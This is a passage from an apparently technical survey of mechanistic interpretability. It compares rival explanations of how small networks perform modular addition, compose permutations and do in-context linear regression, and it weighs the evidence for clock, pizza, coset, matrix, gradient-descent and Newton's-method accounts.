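The network needs several frequencies to separate the right answer from wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high has a logit of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a logit of −0.990, so its total is far below the right answer's when the network adds the two together. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, and the set of frequencies differed between networks.

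Clock logits and pizza logits resemble each other, so a good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated logits from each formula and found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in the logits generated from the other. Nanda and colleagues' fit of 95% is well above that, which is good evidence that their network's logits were closer to a clock's.

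### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a one-layer transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, both trained to add modulo 59. Constant attention gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are, so it can add their vectors but not multiply them. Two diagnostics distinguished the networks.

Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. In the pizza algorithm, the logit depends only on the average of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing *a*'s embedding depends on *b*, and the similarity is cos *w*(*a* − *b*), which averages to zero over all pairs. The measured similarity was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

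The other diagnostic, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the right answer. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A score of 0 means the difference determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm. The scores were 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

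The evidence here is stronger for the pizza algorithm than for the clock. A gradient similarity of 33% is well above the zero expected of a clock. An exact clock gives every pair the same logit for the right answer, so both standard deviations would be zero and distance irrelevance would be undefined. A high distance irrelevance therefore shows only that the variation in the network's logits for the right answer depends little on *a* − *b*.

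Zhong and colleagues also tested the networks after removing all but one circle from the embeddings. In networks with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%. In one such test, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero when the two inputs differed by certain amounts, as expected of the pizza algorithm. In networks with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

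The constant-attention network also learned a partial remedy for opposite numbers. Each main circle had a companion with twice its frequency, on which opposite numbers coincide. The companion's logits are −cos *w*(*a* − *b*) × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), where *w* is the main circle's frequency, so they favour the right answer most strongly for exactly the pairs the main circle can't handle. For 10 + 4, they favour 2 over 8. The companions had little effect by the end of training, since the three main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy.

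Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention to find out when each procedure appears. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza procedure, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Some networks in between may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

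These results cover only networks with nearly perfect circles in their embeddings. Among the transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer met this criterion, but only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Other embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of the algorithms that use them for later work.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

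McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They argue that multilayer perceptrons, which have hidden layers but no attention, also use a version of it.

The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation modulo *n* into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can work out 10 + 5 modulo 12 as follows:

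1. Modulo 3, the numbers are 1 and 2, and their sum is 0. The answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9.
2. Modulo 4, the numbers are 2 and 1, and their sum is 3. The answer must be 3, 7 or 11.
3. Only 3 is on both lists.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a particular factor of n. A circle can represent a coset by placing all its members at the same position. On a twelve-hour clock, 0, 3, 6 and 9 share a position at frequency 4, and 3, 7 and 11 share one at frequency 3.

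If *n* is prime, no two numbers share a position at any frequency. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie next to each other on a circle. At frequency 5 on a twelve-hour clock, the numbers 2, 7, 0, 5 and 10 form an arc centred on 0. A ReLU unit whose input is a cosine centred on 0 is active for these five numbers and outputs zero for the rest. Each frequency gives higher scores to the answers in some arc, and the right answer is the one in all the arcs.

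To compare units with different frequencies, they rename the numbers. For a unit with frequency 5, they list the numbers in the order in which they appear on the circle (0, 5, 10, 3, 8, ...) and rename each number by its place in the list. The unit then has frequency 1. This relabels the inputs, not the units, and it is legitimate because it multiplies every number by 5, which preserves sums: 5(*a* + *b*) = 5*a* + 5*b*. After renaming, units from a clock, a pizza and a multilayer perceptron look alike. But the right renaming depends on the frequency. A single renaming multiplies all of a network's frequencies by the same factor, so it can't turn a network with three frequencies into one with five.

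McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random, and

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ the logit of the right answer exceeds all others by more than δ*m*, where *m* is its maximum. For *n* = 113, a probability of 95% and a margin of a tenth of the maximum, this gives six frequencies. Making *n* ten times as large raises the number only to eight. In trained clocks, pizzas and multilayer perceptrons, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of *n*. An exception is the multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number, which learns about *n*/2 frequencies. Adding layers or a trainable embedding reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

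This evidence supports the view that these networks add up votes from sine waves, but it supports less strongly the claim that they use the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The proof assumes that the logits are sums of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), as in the clock, so a clock with random frequencies would show the same logarithmic growth. McCracken and colleagues also acknowledge that, under their definition, every unit with a sinusoidal input responds to an approximate coset, so finding that units do this adds nothing to the finding that their inputs are sinusoidal.

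Their more specific experiment, with *n* = 66, showed a preference for frequencies that divide 66 and so produce exact cosets. The clock and pizza formulas give no reason to expect this preference. However, networks often learned only one such frequency, along with others that do not divide 66, and the exact theorem can't determine the answer from one coset.

The sinusoidal inputs have been observed in trained networks, but the task does not guarantee them. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units to add modulo 23, and every unit ended up with a single frequency. In their analysis, frequencies compete within each unit, and the one that prevails usually starts out strong, with well-matched phases in the incoming and outgoing weights. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*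 (2026) proves that a single unit trained on the task need not end up with one frequency.

### How sums turn into products

The clock needs products of coordinates and the pizza needs absolute values, but an analysis by He and colleagues of networks without attention makes this contrast less sharp. Each unit in these networks adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and then applies its activation function. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (*u* + *v*)² = *u*² + 2*uv* + *v*², and any function with a suitable even part does something similar. When the researchers replaced ReLU in the trained network with |*x*| or *x*², accuracy stayed at 100%. With *x* or *x*³, which have no even part, it fell to about 4%, the level expected by chance.

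For squared units, each unit's contribution to the logit for *c* is proportional to

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) + terms that depend on the unit's phase)

The phase of a unit is the position at which its wave peaks. If the phases are spread evenly round the circle, the extra terms cancel when the network adds up its units. The squared cosine remains, and like the pizza's factor it is zero for opposite numbers. Even a network that uses every frequency equally therefore has two false peaks in its logits, at 2*a* and 2*b*, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. For odd *n* the right answer still has the highest logit. On a twelve-hour clock with the inputs 10 and 4, however, both false peaks fall on 8, and together they are as high as the peak at 2.

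### The shape of a representation

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at all units of one frequency together. Each pair (*a*, *b*) gives every unit an input, and these inputs are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The points for all pairs form a surface, or manifold, whose shape can be compared across networks.

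Suppose the input to each unit is cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ), before ReLU. Expanding the cosines gives

cos φ cos *wa* − sin φ sin *wa* + cos ψ cos *wb* − sin ψ sin *wb*

If φ = ψ in every unit, the inputs depend only on cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These sums are twice the coordinates of the average in the pizza algorithm, so the points fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the inputs depend on all four sines and cosines, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a projection of the torus.

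Neither shape is the circle that the clock would produce if attention had already added the angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not arise naturally. The theorem alone can't establish this. Its starting assumption already excludes the clock, because cos *w*(*a* + *b*) can't be written as a function of *a* plus a function of *b*. The argument therefore depends on whether trained units satisfy the assumption.

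Networks that add modulo n mostly use the same algorithm. One study trained 703 networks of each of four types to add modulo 59. In examples of three types (networks with constant attention, networks with ordinary attention, and multilayer perceptrons that add the two embeddings), two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance within a frequency. The two attention examples were trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a "pizza" and a "clock". The result is strong evidence that the network published as a clock had not finished adding the angles before its hidden units. The fourth type, multilayer perceptrons that receive the embeddings side by side, formed a torus instead.

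The topological comparison counts the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in each shape. The counts are 1, 0, 0 for a disc, 1, 1, 0 for a circle and 1, 2, 1 for a torus. Networks with either type of attention usually started with a disc and later produced a circle. Stretching or bending a shape doesn't change the counts, so they give less information about a computation than the finding that the points lie in a plane. The method can also misclassify a ring with a small hole as a disc, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in the logits.

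They also claim that networks with the two types of attention are very close on all their measures, but in their own tables the closeness varies by measure. They compared distributions using a distance that is zero when the two are identical. For the input pairs at which units are most active, the distance between the two types of attention was 0.03, compared with at least 0.17 between either type and the networks that form a torus. For gradient symmetry, the distance between the two types was 0.78, so one of the original diagnostics still separates them clearly, though not in every case. Some hidden units in the networks with ordinary attention also received the clock's product, a cos *w*(*a* + *b*) term, in addition to the sum.

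A related abstract by the same group, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, states that both types of network contain both patterns, with pizza-like sums in the first layer and clock-like products in later layers and the logits. This removes part of the conflict with Nanda and colleagues, who needed products to describe the units' activations after ReLU. McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to ReLU, for which sums were enough, so both descriptions can be true of the same unit.

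### Sameness at different levels

McCracken and colleagues define a network's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph, which remains the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue. Zhong and colleagues instead ask how the network combines *a* and *b* on each circle. The two groups can therefore agree on what two networks compute and still disagree about whether the networks run the same algorithm.

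A more general description covers more networks but predicts less about each of them:

| Description | Networks it covers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo *n* | all that solve the task | the outputs |
| Adds up votes from a few frequencies | clocks, pizzas and many multilayer perceptrons | deleting those frequencies ruins accuracy, and deleting others doesn't |
| Pizza | many with constant attention | with one circle left, nearly opposite numbers fail |
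| Pizza with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 | one network modulo 59 | with only circle 17 left, numbers that differ by 26 fail |

The two XOR recipes in the first section counted as different algorithms because a stuck gate affects them differently. By that standard the clock and the pizza are also different, since removing all but one circle makes the pizza fail on particular pairs but leaves an exact clock correct. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes both, but it can't be used to predict which pairs fail. It better explains why a handful of frequencies is enough and why networks with different frequencies all generalise to new pairs. It also excludes some networks, such as one that had only memorised the sums.

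Sager and colleagues used various methods to train multilayer perceptrons to add modulo 31 and found a still finer difference between networks, which they describe as different circuits for the same algorithm. A standard method concentrated the computation in the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. A modified method, which gave every unit a learning signal of the same size, spread it over the equivalent of 254. The spread-out networks coped better with the random deletion of units, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

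Their evidence for a shared algorithm is partial. The clock formula explained 57% of the variance in the logits with the standard method and 42% with the modified one. Adding the pizza formula raised these figures by at most 0.12 percentage points, so it doesn't account for the rest. The fitted clock formula alone gave the right answer for every pair left out of training, so it captures enough of the logits to solve the task, but about half of their variation is still unexplained.

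Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in these networks, which makes them clocks by Zhong and colleagues' criterion. But they receive the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks typically score high on it while their first layer forms a torus. A network's logits can therefore look like a clock's even though its first layer has not yet added any angles.

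## Rival explanations of networks that compose permutations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, in which combining two elements gives another and every element has an inverse. Permutations also form groups, but the order in which they are combined matters. Two teams trained networks of the same design to compose permutations and disagreed about the algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices, while Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that they sort permutations into cosets.

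### The task

Let 213 stand for the permutation of three items that sends 1 to 2 and 2 to 1 and leaves 3 in place. To compose *a* = 213 with *b* = 132, we apply *b* first and then *a*. Item 1 stays at 1 under *b* and then goes to 2 under *a*. Item 2 goes to 3 and stays there, and item 3 goes to 2 and then to 1. So *ab* is 231. In the opposite order, *ba* is 312.

Both teams worked mainly with the 120 permutations of five items, which form 14,400 ordered pairs (*a*, *b*). Their networks have one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and output a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on *a* to a number that depends on *b*, then applies ReLU.

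### Multiplying matrices

A matrix representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. (This is a different sense of "representation" from activation vectors.) If we put three items at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. The sign representation uses only the numbers 1, for permutations made of an even number of swaps, and −1, for the others. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones.

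The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply this by the matrix for the inverse of *c*, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the logit. The trace is highest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when *c* = *ab*.

For modular addition, the irreducible representations are rotations of a circle, and the algorithm becomes the clock.

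Their main evidence came from one network that composed permutations of five items. Two matrix representations, the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The weights for the input permutations could have spanned 120 dimensions but spanned only 17, one for each entry of the two matrices. The researchers could recover the matrix for *ab* from the hidden units almost exactly. In the units for the standard representation, the component encoding this matrix made up only 11.3% of the variance, but deleting it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for uniform guessing.

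### Sorting by cosets

The permutations 123 and 132 both leave item 1 in place, and composing them never produces a permutation that moves it. A subset closed in this way is a subgroup. Composing each of its members with one fixed permutation gives a coset. The cosets here are {123, 132}, {213, 231} and {312, 321}, which send item 1 to positions 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Composing on the other side groups permutations by which item they send to position 1.

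In the account by Stander and colleagues, a typical unit tests whether *ab* sends some item *i* to some position *j*. This happens when *b* sends *i* to a middle position that *a* then sends to *j*. To check this, the unit can take the number of the position that *a* sends to *j*, subtract the number of the position to which *b* sends *i*, and apply ReLU. If the result is positive, *ab* doesn't send *i* to *j*, and the unit lowers the logits of all answers that send *i* to *j*.

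For *a* = 213 and *b* = 132, nine such units have these activations:

| | *j* = 1 | *j* = 2 | *j* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *i* = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *i* = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer, 231, sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and all three entries are zero. Every other answer has at least one positive entry. For example, the entries for 132 add up to 1 and those for 123 add up to 2. Some zeros are uninformative, because ReLU also turns negative differences into zero, but the other units make up for this.

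Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks to compose permutations of five items and 100 to compose permutations of six. For each unit, they measured the ratio of its input's variation within the cosets of a subgroup to its overall variation. For most units, this ratio was less than one millionth for at least one subgroup. In 126 of the 128 five-item networks, removing all the units without a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged.

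They also found a pattern in the output weights that the matrix account does not predict. Units that responded to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For units whose subgroups were only related, such as "leaves item 1 in place" and "leaves item 2 in place", the correlation was about zero, even though such units often belong to the same matrix representation.

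### Why the same evidence fitted both

A unit can record coset membership and a matrix entry at the same time. We can write a permutation of three items as a 3 × 3 table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 2 of column 1 if it sends item 1 to position 2. This table is a matrix representation, and it splits into the triangle's 2 × 2 representation and a trivial one that is always 1. The permutations that send item 1 to position 2 form a coset. A unit that records whether a permutation is in this coset therefore also records an entry of the table.

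The logits don't separate the accounts either. In the example, where the right answer is 231, one could score each answer by its trace or by the number of items that it sends to the right position:

| Possible answers | Trace in the triangle representation | Items sent to the right position |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | 2 | 3 |
| 132, 213, 321 | 0 | 1 |
| 123, 312 | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the count. This is also true of the standard representation for five items, so a network that counts shared cosets produces the logits that the matrix account predicts.

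Stander and colleagues tried to decide between the rival explanations by intervening on the networks, for example by changing the signs of the weights or replacing ReLU with the absolute value. The results matched the coset account's predictions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and zero, so these networks can't use exact cosets, although the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem needs only approximate ones.

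| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five items | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for *a* and *b* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

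Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both groups. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because networks that the account can't describe also pass.

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. The matrix account leaves out how ReLU units multiply matrices, and the coset account leaves out which numbers a unit assigns to the cosets. A bad choice of those numbers could give many wrong answers nearly the same logit as the right one.

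### From an explanation to a guarantee

Requiring an explanation to help prove something about the network can expose such gaps. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test. A researcher writes a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a number, which must not exceed the network's true accuracy even if the explanation is wrong. A record of the program's run, together with an argument that the program is sound, then proves that the network is at least that accurate.

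Two verifiers work without any explanation of the network. One always returns zero as a lower bound on accuracy, which is true but useless. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. An explanation is valuable if it lets a verifier run much faster than the second one and still return a high bound. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a related criticism of earlier work on addition, that a description obtained by listing every input doesn't compress anything.

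Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that an attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
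| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and bound parts of the network separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't calculate, whereas causal scrubbing replaces unexplained activations with values from random inputs. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the network fitted the explanation more closely.

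Worst-case assumptions also accumulate. The attention scores depend on a product of several matrices, each close to a simple form. Gross and colleagues bounded the small leftover part of each matrix separately and combined the worst cases. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. This accumulation makes the method hard to apply to deep networks, even when the explanation is nearly right.

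### Guarantees for permutation networks

Wu and colleagues had to find the missing structure before they could get a useful guarantee. In the networks they could explain, all units for a given matrix representation use the same numbers for the middle positions, and the units cover every combination of *i* and *j*. The nine-unit example above has this form. Up to shift and scale, its numbers 1, 2 and 3 are the positions of a triangle's corners measured along one side. For five items, the standard representation replaces the triangle with five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the matrices permute. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors permuted in this way a ρ-set, where ρ is the matrix representation.

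They proved that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when they belong to one irreducible representation and are constant on cosets, so each team had found half of the description. The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than its product with the sign, which is also four-dimensional. This preference had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the product, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 units for the first and 100 for the second.

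The verifier works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how much the real network's logits could narrow that gap.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this bound. The real network must get all of them right.

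The shared numbers make the second step fast. In the nine-unit example, the margin is 1 for all 36 pairs of permutations, because an answer's logit depends only on how it differs from the right one, so a single run is enough to find the margin. If the real network can reduce the margin by at most 0.4 for some pair, the right answer still has the highest logit for that pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of them. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair, not counting the search for the explanation. The verifier's advantage should grow with larger groups, because its time increases with the square of the number of permutations, while the time for the full check increases with the cube.

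Wu and colleagues' verifier based on the coset account returned 0% for every network, and they got no useful guarantee from the matrix account either. These results are not strong evidence against the earlier accounts, because they depend partly on how the researchers turned each informal explanation into a verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

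Their own account failed for many networks too. In 45 of the 100 networks, units used different numbers for the middle positions or some pairs of vectors were missing, and the guarantee was practically zero. For the other 55, it averaged 91.7%. All 100 had the unit-level patterns that the earlier teams described, so without the proofs, the explanation could easily have seemed to cover them all. It didn't fit 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four items, or 78% of those trained on the group of even permutations of five items.

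### What a guarantee leaves open

A strong guarantee proves that the network performs well, and a fast verifier shows that the explanation captures enough structure to prove this with little computation. Neither proves that the explanation is the only one. The verifier needs the idealised weights, which can be described either as tests of coset membership or as products of vectors and matrices. A different explanation might also lead to an equally short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, which are only two of the virtues it considers.

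The guarantee also covers only the quantity in the theorem. Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its answers, but got no meaningful result. An accuracy guarantee also doesn't establish how the network would respond if an activation were changed, which is what interchange interventions test.

Recent theory explains part of the structure. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with squared units, trained on all pairs by an idealised form of gradient descent. They proved that each unit almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (with its complex conjugate), with weights that depend on the matrix through a single pair of vectors. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, describe this property as essentially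 equivalent to the ρ-set account. The property doesn't produce cosets by itself, because they also require some permutation other than the identity to leave one of the vectors unchanged, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Cosets also appear in networks that track a long product of permutations. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) examined this for the 60 even permutations of five items, using a subgroup with 20 cosets. When two input sequences had products in the same coset, the network's outputs on identical further inputs agreed at least 99.5% of the time, compared with at most 1.2% for different cosets. Transferring the coset from one run to another required two components of the network's state, one of them a four-dimensional matrix representation. A full description of this network therefore also needs both cosets and representations.

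The proofs are hard to extend to larger networks, mainly because people have so far written them by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes deriving the proofs from a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary model trained to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features.

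## Trained predictors compared with gradient descent and Bayesian inference

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and several groups have proposed that the model runs a known learning method on the examples as it reads them. The proposed methods are numerical and approach an answer step by step, and many of them end at the same answer.

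The standard test task is linear regression. Each prompt contains *N* examples, which are input vectors *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ = *w*·*x*ᵢ, and ends with a query *x*<sub>q</sub> whose label the model has to predict. The vector *w* differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

### One gradient step as an attention layer

Suppose a linear predictor starts with *w* = 0 and learns by gradient descent on the error

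*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The gradient is (1/*N*) Σ (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ, which at *w* = 0 equals −(1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. One step of size η therefore changes *w* to (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and the prediction for the query is

(η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*<sub>q</sub>)

An attention head without softmax can compute exactly this sum. Its keys are the inputs *x*ᵢ, its values are the labels *y*ᵢ, its query is *x*<sub>q</sub>, and its output matrix multiplies the total by η/*N*. This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022).

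With the examples 1→2 and 2→4 and the query 3, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. A step size of 0.1 gives a prediction of 1.5, and a step size of 0.4 gives 6, the right answer. But 0.4 is right only for inputs of this size. With the examples 2→4 and 4→8, the same step size gives 24, although the right answer is still 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer of this kind on random problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using a step size tuned for the task. On 10,000 new problems, the two gave almost the same predictions. Their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes with each coordinate of the query, also agreed almost perfectly. For a linear predictor, the sensitivities are the weights it infers from the examples.

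Different algorithms could still pass these tests, so they also compared the layer's weights with those of the construction. They corrected for a scale factor that doesn't affect the output, then averaged the trained and constructed weights. The averaged layer had the same error as either original. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer's error also rose along with gradient descent's.

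For this small architecture the evidence is strong, and theory explains the result. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the weights with the lowest possible error carry out one gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved a version for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The best layer then uses preconditioned gradient descent, which has a different step size for each direction. If the inputs have variance λᵢ along direction *i*, the best step size is

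1 / ((*N* + 1)λᵢ/*N* + Σλₖ/*N*)

With ten examples and variances of 1 and 0.01, the step sizes are 0.83 and 8.9. Training stores these step sizes in the weights, so the layer can't adjust them to an unusual prompt.

However, one gradient descent step from zero is a very short procedure, and the same formula also describes a weighted sum of the labels, in which examples more aligned with the query get more weight. The layer's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well.

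Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with GD++, a variant that also shrinks the inputs along the directions with the most variance before each step, so that one step size suits all directions better. For a five-layer network, they had to fit a step size and a shrinkage factor for each layer. The predictions and sensitivities then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the error. The weights therefore support the claim about five layers less than the claim about one.

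A layer does not have to correspond to a step of gradient descent. When inputs and labels were given as separate tokens, a two-layer transformer matched one step rather than two. Its first layer apparently joined each input to its label.

### Different methods with the same predictions

The main rival to gradient descent is to solve the regression directly. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ‖*w*‖², and its solution is

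*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where the rows of *X* are the inputs and *y* lists the labels. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. In the example above, *w* is 10/(5 + λ), so least squares predicts 6 and ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts 5.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers with softmax on eight-dimensional problems. A 16-layer model's predictions were very close to those of least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many vectors *w* fitted them all, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest one. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the best match was ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the entries of *w*. This is the Bayesian answer, which has the lowest expected error for problems drawn this way.

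The best-matching algorithm was different for smaller models. One step of gradient descent matched single-layer models best, though not closely. Ridge regression best matched models with two to four layers, and least squares best matched those with eight or more.

These matches are weak evidence about the steps inside a good model. On the training distribution, a predictor's expected squared error equals the Bayesian answer's expected squared error plus the mean squared distance between the two answers. Any model with nearly the lowest possible error must therefore agree closely with the Bayesian answer, whatever algorithm it uses.

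Akyürek and colleagues also probed the model for intermediate quantities. They could recover *X*ᵀ*y* from about layer 7 and the least-squares *w* from about layer 12, and the probes did much worse on a model trained with a single fixed *w*. This shows that the model computes something like *w* from the prompt, but not which method it uses, since gradient descent, ridge regression and the method described next all use *X*ᵀ*y*.

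### Rates of convergence

Newton's method, in the version relevant here, finds the inverse of *S* = *X*ᵀ*X* by repeating

*M* ← 2*M* − *MSM*

and uses *MX*ᵀ*y* as its estimate of *w*. It is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the example, *S* is 5 and *X*ᵀ*y* is 10. If *M* starts at 0.1 and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.2, the two methods pass through some of the same predictions:

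| Newton iterations | Prediction for the query 3 | Gradient steps needed for the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.625 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.977 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.9999 | 16 |

Each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match its result, so we can distinguish the methods by how quickly they progress, but not by any single prediction in the table.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared a transformer's layers with steps of Newton's method and gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional problems and fitted a new readout to every layer, so that each layer gave its own prediction. For each layer, they then found how many steps of each method gave the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching number of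 Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

A repeat of the test used inputs with 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had with equal variances.

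This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in these models, but it doesn't single out Newton's method. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also kept pace with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent converged at a similar rate. Their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method uses one layer per iteration, plus eight extra layers. The trained transformer advanced by about three iterations per layer, so it can't be following that construction.

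Other properties can distinguish methods with similar errors. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had about the same error as five Newton iterations. But the LSTM predicted recent examples better than early ones, while five Newton iterations did equally well on both. In this respect the LSTM resembled online gradient descent, which takes one step per example.

### Unfamiliar and misleading inputs

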